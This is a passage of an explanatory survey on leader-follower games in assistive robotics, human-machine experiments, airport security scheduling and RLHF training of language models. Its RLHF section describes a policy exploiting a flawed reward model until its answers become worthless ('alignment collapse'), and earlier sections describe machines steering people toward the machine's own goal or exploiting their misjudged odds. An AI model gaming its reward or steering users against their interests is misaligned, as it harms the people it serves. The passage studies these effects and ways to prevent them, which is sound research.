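| Nash play, with the same cost of effort as the patient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Matches the patient's effort | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Supplies the rest if she contributes at least 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

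A robot that always completes the movement gives the patient no reason to try. Penalizing the robot for its own effort makes it leave some of the work to her. Also rewarding it for the patient's effort makes no difference under Nash play in this one-step game, because the robot takes her effort as given. The reward affects the robot's choice only if the robot leads, anticipating how she will respond to its help.

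A leading robot does best to commit to a rule for responding to the user's effort, as in a reverse Stackelberg game. If the robot matches her effort, she contributes 1.2. If it contributed a fixed 1.2 instead, she would contribute only 0.9, because she would get the help whether or not she tried.

The last rule in the table gets even more effort from her. If she contributes 2, the robot completes the movement and her cost is 4. If she contributes less, the robot does nothing and her lowest possible cost is 4.5. She therefore contributes 2, more than she would without a robot. The robot could require up to about 2.12 before working alone would have a lower cost for her.

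But whether the rule works depends on how hard the movement is for her. If her cost of effort doubles, her total cost is 8 if she meets the requirement and 6 if she makes her best unaided attempt. She then contributes only 1 and gets no help, although she is the patient who needs it most. To make the requirement worth meeting, the robot would have to lower it to about 1.73. It could estimate her ability from her movements, as Li and colleagues' controller does with a person's control strategy, but a patient who feigned weakness would then get an easier target. A therapist may also reasonably object to withholding help from someone who is trying. Reducing help gradually as her effort falls would be gentler, but would give her less reason to make the full effort.

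The closest experimental evidence described so far comes from Losey and Sadigh's pendulum robot, which got people to do more of the work. But the participants weren't patients, and the experiment didn't measure whether the extra effort led to lasting improvement.

### Which arrangements have been tried on people

Studies of shared control and guidance use the words "leader" and "game" for quite different arrangements.

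| Study | Who leads | Solution used | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering experiment summarised by Franceschi and colleagues | Neither | Nash | Six people |
| Franceschi and colleagues, role arbitration | The person or the robot has more influence, but neither commits first | Joint plan or feedback Nash | Five people |
| Yeravdekar | Neither, or one of the two | Open-loop Nash and Stackelberg | Simulated driver |
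| Zhao and Zhu, assisted driving | The assistance system | Feedback Stackelberg with a partly random driver | Simulated drivers |
| Zhao and colleagues, sorting objects | The more capable arm | Feedback Stackelberg | Simulated robots |
| Zhao and Zhu and Zhao and Zhu, guiding vehicles | The guiding robot | Open-loop Stackelberg, recalculated at every step | Simulated robots |
| Zhao and colleagues, assembly | The more advanced robot | Stackelberg, with policies that depend on the current state | Simulated robots |

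The experiments with people in this table used Nash play or joint plans, and the Stackelberg leaders were tested only in simulation, so these studies provide no evidence about how a person holding the wheel or handle would respond to a machine that committed first. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same motor and goals, and let the machine anticipate the person's response in only one group.

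## Whether people respond as the model assumes

A leader can choose its best commitment only if it can predict how the follower will respond. In the driving study, people moved in the direction the car's designers intended, but their responses didn't exactly match the car's model of them. Experimenters can measure responses more precisely by giving people a cost function and observing how well they minimise it.

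Benjamin Chasnov, Lillian Ratliff and Samuel Burden did this in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. They released a preprint in 2023, and a journal version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. The figures below come from the preprint.

### Keeping a bar small

Participants moved a cursor left or right in a web browser to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The height of the bar represented the person's current cost, which depended on the cursor's position $h$ and on a number $m$ chosen by a program. The participants couldn't see $m$. The costs of the person and the machine were

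$$c_H=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125},\qquad c_M=\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm.$$

The person's cost is zero at $h=0.1$ and $m=0.7$, and the machine's is zero at $h=0$ and $m=0$, so no outcome minimises both costs.

The person's best response to a fixed $m$ is $h=m/3-2/15$, and the machine's best response to a fixed $h$ is $m=h$. Both hold only at $h=m=-0.2$, the Nash equilibrium. If the person leads and the machine always responds with $m=h$, her cost becomes $\tfrac25h^2-\tfrac{4}{25}h+\tfrac{12}{125}$, which is lowest at $h=0.2$.

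| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Machine leads by fixing $m$ | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts how the other reacts | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people and a different way for the machine to adapt. None of the experiments tested a machine that leads by fixing $m$ at −0.08.

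### A faster machine gives the person the lead

In the experiment on speed, the machine moved $m$ towards $h$ sixty times a second, closing a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap each time. With $\alpha=0.003$, it took almost four seconds to close half the gap. With $\alpha=0.1$, it took about a ninth of a second, and with $\alpha=1$ the machine copied the cursor. With $\alpha=0$, $m$ stayed at −0.2. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven speeds, in random order.

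As the machine got faster, play shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the point where the person leads. With the motionless machine, people's average position was about −0.18, which did not differ significantly from the predicted −0.2 ($p=0.20$). With the copying machine it was about 0.19, not significantly different from 0.2 ($p=0.49$). In both conditions, the average was far from the other equilibrium. (These averages, and the ones below, are worked out from the reported test statistics.)

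The shift makes sense because people judge a move by making it and watching the bar. If the machine is slow, the bar shows only the effect of the person's move, so she settles on the best response to the machine's current position. If the machine is fast, the bar also includes its reaction, so she ends up acting as the leader without having to know the machine's cost function or think about how it will respond.

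Chasnov and colleagues point out that changing the players' speeds wouldn't move the equilibrium if both followed the slope of their own cost and ignored the other's reaction, so speed alone doesn't explain the shift seen in people. Their simulated person reproduces the shift by trying a small move, waiting while the machine adjusts several times, and then comparing costs.

The experimenters fixed the machine at its Nash action, so the Nash result is partly built into the design. It shows that people can find the best response to a fixed action. This is still useful evidence, because a follower must do the same when the leader has committed to an action.

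In the earlier steering game, a driver and a motor that kept adjusting to each other reached the Nash solution. The experiment suggests that if the motor reacts much faster than the driver can judge the effect of her own steering, she may instead become the leader, which lowered both sides' costs in the steering game. But a driver feels the motor's force through the wheel, so a result from moving a bar on a screen may not apply to steering.

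Two people sharing a task probably react at more similar speeds. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) studied movement versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*. Pairs of people mostly reached Nash solutions, while a single person playing both roles, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions.

The outcome also depends on what people can see. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) compared showing people their current cost with showing them a heat map of the costs around the cursor, and reported that the choice of display can change the predicted outcome. A heat map calculated for the machine's current action would encourage people to respond to that action, as in Nash play, even if the machine is about to change it.

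### A machine that models the person's reactions

In another experiment, the machine used a rule of the form $m=Lh+\ell$ and tried to learn how the person reacted to it. It began by copying the cursor ($L=1$, $\ell=0$). Trials came in pairs, and in the second trial of each pair the machine added a small constant to its rule. By comparing how far $h$ and $m$ had moved, it estimated the person's slope $L_H$, the change in her action for each unit of change in its own. It then adopted the slope that would be best if $L_H$ stayed the same:

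$$L=\frac{1-2L_H}{1-L_H}.$$

When the machine copies the cursor, theory predicts a human slope of $L_H=-0.2$, so the machine raises its own slope to 7/6. The new rule changes the person's best response to a slope of about −0.35, so the machine has to estimate it again. In theory, the process settles at a machine slope of about 1.35 and a human slope of about −0.54. Each side's belief about the other's reactions is then correct, and each side's rule is best given that belief. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.

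After ten rounds, neither slope differed significantly from its predicted value. The actions had moved only part of the way toward their predicted values, averaging about 0.25 for the person (predicted 0.28) and 0.33 for the machine (predicted 0.37). They differed significantly from both the starting point and the prediction.

Modelling the person made the machine worse off. In theory, the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043 while the person's falls from 0.080 to 0.060, and the measured costs moved in the same directions. The machine wrongly treated the slope of the person's response as fixed, when it depended partly on the machine's own rule. An accurate model of how someone reacts now may not help a leader that ignores how a new rule will change those reactions.

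### Steering someone who responds optimally

In the remaining experiment, the machine took this effect into account. It again started by copying the cursor and used two slightly different slopes in each pair of trials. But this time it compared its own costs in the two trials and changed its slope in the direction that lowered them, without estimating the person's cost function.

The outcome is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a response rule. If the machine uses $m=Lh$, the person can only choose among the combinations on that line. Her best choice is

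$$h=\frac{22L-10}{35L^2-50L+75}.$$

This is 0.2 when $L=1$ and zero when $L=5/11$ (about 0.45). With that slope, her best choice makes both numbers zero, which is the machine's optimum.

To see why she stays there, suppose both numbers are zero and she moves the cursor slightly to the right. Her own movement raises her cost by $2/15$ per unit, while each unit the machine moves to the right lowers it by $22/75$. If the machine moves $5/11$ as far as she does, the two effects cancel. The same happens if she moves to the left. Larger movements in either direction raise her cost, so the bar gives her a reason to stay where she is.

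The method works only if the machine's action $m$ affects her cost, because otherwise no rule could change her choice. The machine also has to observe $h$ and know its own target, because the rule has to pass through that target. Unlike the speed limiter, it doesn't have to announce the rule or get her to believe a threat, because she feels the rule's effect every time she moves.

The supplement's formal definition of this equilibrium mistakenly has the machine choose the rule that minimises the person's cost, $c_H$, instead of its own, $c_M$. Under that definition, the machine would hold $m$ at 0.7, the person would choose $h=0.1$, and her cost would be zero. The supplement's later derivation uses the machine's cost and gives the equilibrium described above.

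### How far the machine got

Over ten rounds, people's average position moved from about 0.17 to 0.04, and the machine's cost fell by almost 80%. Neither the final actions ($p=0.07$ for the person's and $0.06$ for the machine's) nor the machine's cost ($p=0.07$) differed significantly from the machine's optimum. The machine's slope was still about 0.53, significantly above the predicted 0.45.

The evidence that the machine reached its optimum is weaker than it appears. The preprint gives the sample size as 20, but the test statistics, effect sizes and p-values it reports for this experiment fit only a sample of about ten. With 20 people and the same averages and spread, the difference between the final actions and the optimum would have been statistically significant. The data still clearly show that the machine steered people most of the way to it.

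Chasnov and colleagues repeated the steering experiment with a machine that initially ignored the cursor, and again with nine different targets for the machine. They also repeated all three main experiments with cost functions that weren't quadratic. In each case, people's typical actions moved towards the predicted outcomes. These repeats make it less likely that the results depend on one particular pair of cost functions, but the same team ran them using the same kind of online task.

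They describe the steering as being at the person's expense. This is true relative to the start of the experiment, when she leads, because her predicted cost rises from 0.080 to 0.096. But that is still well below the 0.144 of the Nash equilibrium, so whether the machine has harmed her depends on which outcome is used for comparison. A designer who compared the response rule only with Nash play could present it as good for both sides, even though a machine that just copied the cursor would serve her better.

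### People who watch a guard before choosing

People can find a good response in the bar task by trial and error, but the follower in a security game has to rely on what she knows about how likely the leader is to take each action. Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling security patrols with a Stackelberg model in 2007. The method behind it assumes that attackers know the exact odds of meeting a patrol and always choose the best target.

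Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested these assumptions with a game about pirates. Three pirates guarded three of eight doors, and the guarded doors were chosen at random according to odds set in advance. The participant picked a door and received a reward if it was unguarded or a penalty if it was guarded. The 218 participants played a total of 2,960 games under four sets of payoffs and four conditions that differed in how well participants could observe the pirates' strategy.

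Their method, called COBRA, allows for two ways in which people depart from the usual model. The first is that people may choose any response whose value is within some amount $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the leader prepares for whichever of these is worst for it. The second is anchoring, a tendency to start by assuming that all possibilities are equally likely and to move too slowly away from that assumption. If the leader takes one of $n$ actions with probability $x$, COBRA assumes that the follower perceives the probability as

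$$x'=\frac{\alpha}{n}+(1-\alpha)x.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the anchoring. It is zero for someone who perceives the odds correctly and one for someone who has learned nothing about them. Designers have to choose it by estimating how much the follower will have observed.

Pita and colleagues explain Stackelberg games with the two-by-two game used earlier, except that the follower gets 2 instead of 1 when the players choose row 2 and column 2. The follower then prefers column 2 when she thinks the probability of row 1 is below two thirds. The figures below use this game with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.5$.

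| What the leader allows for | Probability of row 1 | Leader's payoff if the allowance is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 3.67 |
| Nearly optimal responses | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| Anchoring | 0.83 | 3.83 |
| Both | 0.70 | 3.70 |

A leader that allows for nearly optimal responses plays more cautiously, much as it stays back from the boundary when the follower has seen only a few draws. A leader that allows for anchoring can be less cautious here, because the follower thinks the odds are more even than they are, so the leader can play row 1 more often before she switches to column 1. But if she actually perceives the odds correctly and the leader plays row 1 with probability 0.7, she picks column 1 and the leader gets only 1.7.

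In the experiments, the version of COBRA that allowed for both departures earned significantly higher rewards than existing methods. The theoretically optimal method sometimes did worse than even simple baselines, such as giving every possible arrangement of the guards the same probability. Pita and colleagues conclude that anchoring may matter under all four observation conditions, so better observation doesn't necessarily remove it.

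Pita, Yang and colleagues discuss COBRA alongside BRQR, an alternative model of such followers that treats people's responses as partly random, as some of the earlier driver models do.

An assistant shouldn't use anchoring the way a security service does. In the example, a leader that accounts only for anchoring gets the follower to pick column 2, which is actually worth 0.33 to her, although column 1 would be worth 0.83. An airport has no reason to correct an attacker's mistake about its patrols, but an assistant that knows a person has misjudged how it will behave should usually tell her, even if exploiting the error would serve its own objective better.

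The two lines of research may be compatible. People in the bar task received continuous feedback and had up to 40 seconds to find a good response, while participants in the pirate game had to weigh rewards and penalties against probabilities. Shared steering is more like the bar task, since the driver feels the effect of each adjustment. Deciding how to respond to an announced speed limiter rule is closer to the pirate game, so a designer has less reason to expect the driver to choose exactly the best response.

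### From the bar task to real assistance

Chasnov and colleagues suggest that their methods could help machines such as exoskeletons and prosthetic limbs adapt to their users without first estimating the users' cost functions. This is plausible because it is often easier for such devices to measure how a person responds than what she wants. But the experiments leave out several features of real assistance.

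The experimenters told participants to keep the bar small and paid them a fixed $2 however well they did, so participants had no stake in the result beyond the instructions. This makes the results easy to interpret, since everyone had the same known goal. But someone wearing an exoskeleton may care about comfort, speed and balance at once, and her priorities may change when she gets tired. A rule tuned to her earlier responses may then lead to an outcome the designer didn't intend.

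Real assistive devices also have more than one setting to adjust. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, applies game theory to devices that translate signals from a user's body into commands while both the user and the translating algorithm adapt. Testing a small change to each of such a device's many settings in its own pair of trials, as the steering experiment did for its one slope, would take much longer.

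In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people performed a tracking task while physically interacting with a machine that estimated their cost functions as they moved. The estimated weight they gave to accurate positioning rose and levelled off within about 15 seconds when they were told to participate actively, and fell rapidly when they were told to be passive. This suggests that a machine can detect a change in effort within seconds. But the paper calls the resulting behaviour an "apparent Nash equilibrium" because the behaviour depends on the machine's model of the person, and the study didn't test whether people would follow a machine that committed first.

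The experiments by Chasnov and colleagues were also much shorter than everyday use of an assistive device. They lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and the steering took place over 20 trials of 20 seconds each. Someone who uses a device for months has more opportunity to notice that it is moving her towards its own goal, but she may also get so used to it that she stops exploring alternatives.

A participant in the steering experiment who knew what the machine was doing could do better by committing to a position herself. Suppose she kept the cursor at 0.2 regardless of the bar. The machine's best slope would then be 1, so it would not change its rule, and her cost would stay at 0.080. If she instead responds optimally to each small change in the slope, her cost eventually rises to 0.096, even though each adjustment lowers it slightly at the time. When the slope has fallen to 0.9, for example, moving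 the cursor from 0.2 to 0.17 lowers her cost from 0.0854 to 0.0850. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning at its level, though the machine could then adopt a still more sophisticated strategy. They didn't see this happen, but their participants had been told only to keep the bar small.

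## Leader-follower games in language-model training

Since 2023, researchers have also used leader-follower games to train language models. In these games, both players are computer models, and a training program controls what each sees and how fast it adapts.

Developers commonly tune language models on human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences by scoring each response. The developers then adjust the language model (the policy) to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The policy often produces responses that the reward model overrates, so many developers retrain the reward model on comparisons of the latest responses and then adjust the policy again. This makes the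 problem nested, because changing the policy changes the reward model's training data, which changes the scores that the policy was supposed to raise.

### What ordinary training leaves out

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. $L(\theta,\phi)$ is the reward model's error on the policy's responses, and $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the policy's average score minus the penalty for drifting. The leader solves

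$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)),\qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi).$$

As with the merging car, a small change in the leader's choice affects its payoff both directly and through the follower:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term. It improves the policy against the current reward model, retrains the reward model, and repeats. Gauthier and colleagues call the second term "parameter steering".

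In an invented example, the policy chooses only the length of its answers, $\theta$ hundred words. An answer is worth $4\theta-\theta^2$ to readers, so the best length is 200 words, which is worth 4, and a 400-word answer is worth nothing. The reward model is crude and awards $\phi$ points per hundred words, for a score of $\phi\theta$. Retraining it on answers of length $\theta$ gives $\phi=4-\theta$, which makes the score equal to the value to readers at that length.

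Ordinary training then goes wrong as follows:

1. The policy writes 200-word answers, and the reward model learns to award 2 points per hundred words. The score of 4 is correct.
2. At 2 points per hundred words, longer answers would score more, so the policy lengthens them.
3. At 300 words, answers are worth 3, and retraining cuts the award to 1 point per hundred words. The score is correct again, but it still rises with length, so the policy keeps going.
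4. The policy stops at 400 words, where the award is zero and the answers are worthless.

A leader allows for the retraining. Here $\partial J/\partial\theta=4-\theta$, $\partial J/\partial\phi=\theta$ and $d\phi^*/d\theta=-1$, so the full gradient is $4-2\theta$.

| Answer length | Ordinary gradient | Steering term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 300 words | 1 | −3 | −2 |
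| 400 words | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of ordinary training "alignment collapse". In their small simulations, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people value, and a larger reward model substantially improved ordinary training.

Foresight can't correct errors in the human judgements themselves. If the people comparing answers overrate length by 1 point per hundred words, the leader settles on 250 words, which has a value of 3.75 to readers. Ordinary training ends at 500 words, with a value of −5.

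### Testing foresight on a language model

The exact steering term takes too much computation for a large reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore estimate how much retraining on a response would change its score, and penalize the response if the score would fall. One version of this correction uses the true preferences to measure the reward model's error. The other, called lookahead, estimates the error by comparing the two most recent versions of the reward model.

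The experiments tested both methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with another small Llama model in place of human judges. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt and then learned from the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, with the policies' identities hidden.

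| Comparison with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first comparison is biased towards the correction, because it used the simulated judge to choose among the eight responses and ordinary training did not. Some or all of the gain may come from that extra information. The lookahead correction did not use the judge to choose responses, but its advantage is small. The paper reports $p=0.029$ from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057.

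### Followers that work against the policy

The policy also leads in STA-RLHF, an earlier method that Makar-Limanov and colleagues proposed in 2024. It commits to its parameters, and the reward model responds. Gauthier and colleagues describe STA-RLHF's way of solving the nested problem as heuristic, and note that in *PARL* (2023) the policy is instead the follower.

Other methods train the policy against an opponent. In Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues' *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024), known as SPAC, the follower is a critic that, given the policy's responses, chooses a reward function that fits the recorded human preferences but scores those responses as low as it can. A policy that does well against this critic isn't relying on an overestimated reward. With $n$ recorded comparisons and $T$ rounds of training, the trained policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly like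 $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt T$, provided the data cover the responses that the best policy would give.

Ji and colleagues used SPAC to train a version of Mistral-7B on about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 60.10 to 64.47. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, reached 61.95, and the best round of a self-play method called SPIN reached 62.68. The experiments used a single random seed, so they don't show how much these averages vary between runs.

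In SGPO, a 2025 method by Chu and colleagues, the policy commits first, and the follower distorts the preference data by picking the worst distribution within a distance $\epsilon$ of the observed one. The policy's regret is at most proportional to $\epsilon$. Their algorithm started from 2,000 labelled comparisons, about a thirtieth of UltraFeedback, and labelled further responses itself. Within three rounds it reached GPT-4 win rates of 35.82% with Mistral-7B and 40.12% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

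### A follower that improves the leader's answer

A reward model gives every response a single score, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability $p(y\succ y')$ that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$. The leader $\pi$ commits to a response, and the follower $\omega$ sees it and tries to write a better one. Without the penalties for drifting, they solve

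$$\max_\pi\ \min_\omega\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid y)}\big[p(y\succ y')\big].$$

In the example, the leader picks A because A wins 40% of comparisons against its best reply, C. B would win only 35% against its best reply, and C only 25%. If both players chose simultaneously, each would, at the Nash equilibrium, play A half the time, B a fifth of the time and C the rest, and each would win 50% of comparisons.

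The leader is therefore worse off here than under simultaneous play. In the standard Stackelberg game, it could commit to the same mixture and still secure 50%, because the follower would see only the probabilities. Here the follower sees the response itself, so randomising no longer helps, just as it doesn't help the leader who shows the follower the result of a coin toss.

The benefit goes to the user, who can keep asking for another answer. The follower replies to A with C and to C with B, so everyone has seen their favourite by the third answer. After three independent draws from the Nash mixture, about 69% would have seen theirs. (With only three possible answers, a rule against repeating oneself would work just as well.)

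Pásztor and colleagues trained a single Qwen2.5-0.5B model to play both leader and follower, using a preference model learned from human ratings. They compared it with RLOO, which uses a reward model, and Nash-MD-PG, which is designed to find the Nash equilibrium.

| Response | Preferred to the untrained model | Preferred to RLOO | Preferred to Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's answer | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
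| Follower's revision | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The follower has the advantage of a second attempt, but a second attempt alone isn't enough to improve an answer. When Nash-MD-PG revised its own answers, the preference model favoured the revisions only 49.3% of the time. However, the same preference model also guided training, so part of the follower's gain could be specific to that model.

A larger experiment tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on outside benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which approximates human comparisons, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.83% to 35.04% for the leader and 44.57% for the follower, compared with 33.37% for a DPO version. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions, accuracy rose from 67.46% to 71.71% for the leader but fell to 61.92% for the follower. The DPO version scored 75.23%. The benchmark table includes no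 Nash-trained model of this size, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order of moves contributed.

### Searching for a preference model's mistakes

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), Formenti, Agrawal and Garg used the same order of moves to find comparisons that a preference model gets wrong. They trained five preference models on separate parts of UltraFeedback and measured how much the models' predictions disagreed. The leader writes a response that should keep disagreement low whatever the alternative. The follower sees that response and writes the alternative that makes disagreement as high as possible.

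Disagreement was a useful but imperfect sign of error. The five models' average prediction agreed with a synthetic judge on 92.0% of the comparisons with the least disagreement and 59.4% of those with the most. (Each group was a tenth of the comparisons.)

Formenti and colleagues then compared the trained players with the untrained ones. They flagged any comparison with enough disagreement to rank in the top tenth of the untrained players' comparisons.

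| Share of generated comparisons | Trained players | Untrained players |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Flagged and wrong | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Wrong, flagged or not | 19.4% | 34.3% |

The trained players found more than twice as many flagged errors for each comparison they generated. But they did worse at directing scarce human labels, which is the paper's aim. Only 29.7% of their flagged comparisons were errors, compared with about 44% for the untrained players (4.4 divided by 10). Even labelling the untrained players' comparisons at random would find errors 34.3% of the time. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge the higher overall error rate and say it is not yet established whether correcting the errors makes the preference model more robust.

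### Is it more than nested optimisation?

The methods differ in what the leader commits to and in what their proofs guarantee.

| Method | Leader's commitment | What the follower responds to | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| STA-RLHF | The policy | The policy's responses | The solution method is heuristic |
| Foresighted training (Gauthier) | The policy | The policy's responses, with preference labels | An exact gradient, if the reward model has one best fit |
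| SPAC | The policy | The policy's responses and recorded preferences | Approaches the best policy if the data cover its responses |
| SGPO | The policy | The policy, by shifting the preference data | Regret at most proportional to the allowed shift |
| Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback | One response | The prompt and that response | A unique equilibrium, approached by the average of the policies during training |
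| Disagreement game (Formenti) | One response | The prompt and that response | A unique equilibrium, approached by the final policies in a simplified version |

(Uniqueness in the last two rows depends on the penalties for drifting.)

The game arguably only renames nested, or bilevel, optimisation. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes models that are identical under two names from those that a theorem connects and those that merely look alike. The policy and reward model in RLHF fall into the first group. Gauthier and colleagues themselves call the game and bilevel optimisation "conceptually equivalent", and one can derive the steering term with calculus alone.

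In the last two methods in the table, the leader can even ignore the follower's reaction and still move in the right direction, as long as the follower stays close to its best response. This works because the players' payoffs are exactly opposed. At the follower's best response, a small change in its parameters doesn't affect its own payoff, so it doesn't affect the leader's either, and the steering term is zero.

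The Stackelberg equilibria of these methods are also Nash equilibria of a game in which the follower chooses a rule for answering each response the leader could give. In the example with three answers, A is still the leader's best choice if the follower's rule is fixed. These methods differ from ordinary Nash training in that the follower sees the leader's response.

The framing does help designers notice choices they might otherwise make by default. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits sequential formulations with bringing commitment and asymmetry into alignment, but warns against overstating the role of game theory. When designers ask which player should anticipate the other, they can see the term that ordinary RLHF drops. Considering the follower's objective also leads them to the pessimistic critic and the worst-case preferences, which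 come with proofs of robustness.

There is also some evidence that a follower learns better when the leader adapts during training. Formenti and colleagues found that a follower trained this way obeyed instructions more accurately, on all four IFEval measures, than one trained with a fixed leader. This comparison tests whether the leader should learn, but it doesn't test whether the leader should move first.

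### What carries over to a machine and a person

These games are training methods, whereas an assistance game models how a machine and a person interact. The training program puts the leader's response into the follower's prompt and adjusts the follower until it responds well, and can hold the leader fixed during this process. An assistant can't arrange any of this for a person, who may miss its commitment, misunderstand it or doubt that it will last.

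These methods treat the preferences people supply for training as data. Cai and colleagues describe separate research that models people as players who may misreport their preferences to influence the final model. A care-home resident might similarly exaggerate her pain to get more visits from a robot.

The effect of move order carries over because it depends on what the second player can see. A person who revises an assistant's draft can respond to the actual text, as the follower model can. Unlike the model, she also knows what she wants. If she ranks the three answers B, C, A, she would go straight from A to B, while the follower model would offer her C first.

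How fast each player learns also matters in both settings. Formenti and colleagues prove that their simplified algorithm converges if the follower adapts faster than the leader, and in the bar-shrinking experiment, people came to lead when the machine adapted faster than they did. But a fast follower isn't sufficient. In the answer-length example, the reward model retrains fully after every change, but ordinary training still ends at 400 words because the policy's update doesn't account for the retraining.

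The training results don't show that a person will observe or trust a commitment. At every step, the simplified algorithm updates the follower's reply to every possible response, including those the leader hasn't given, whereas a person using an assistant sees only the responses it gives.
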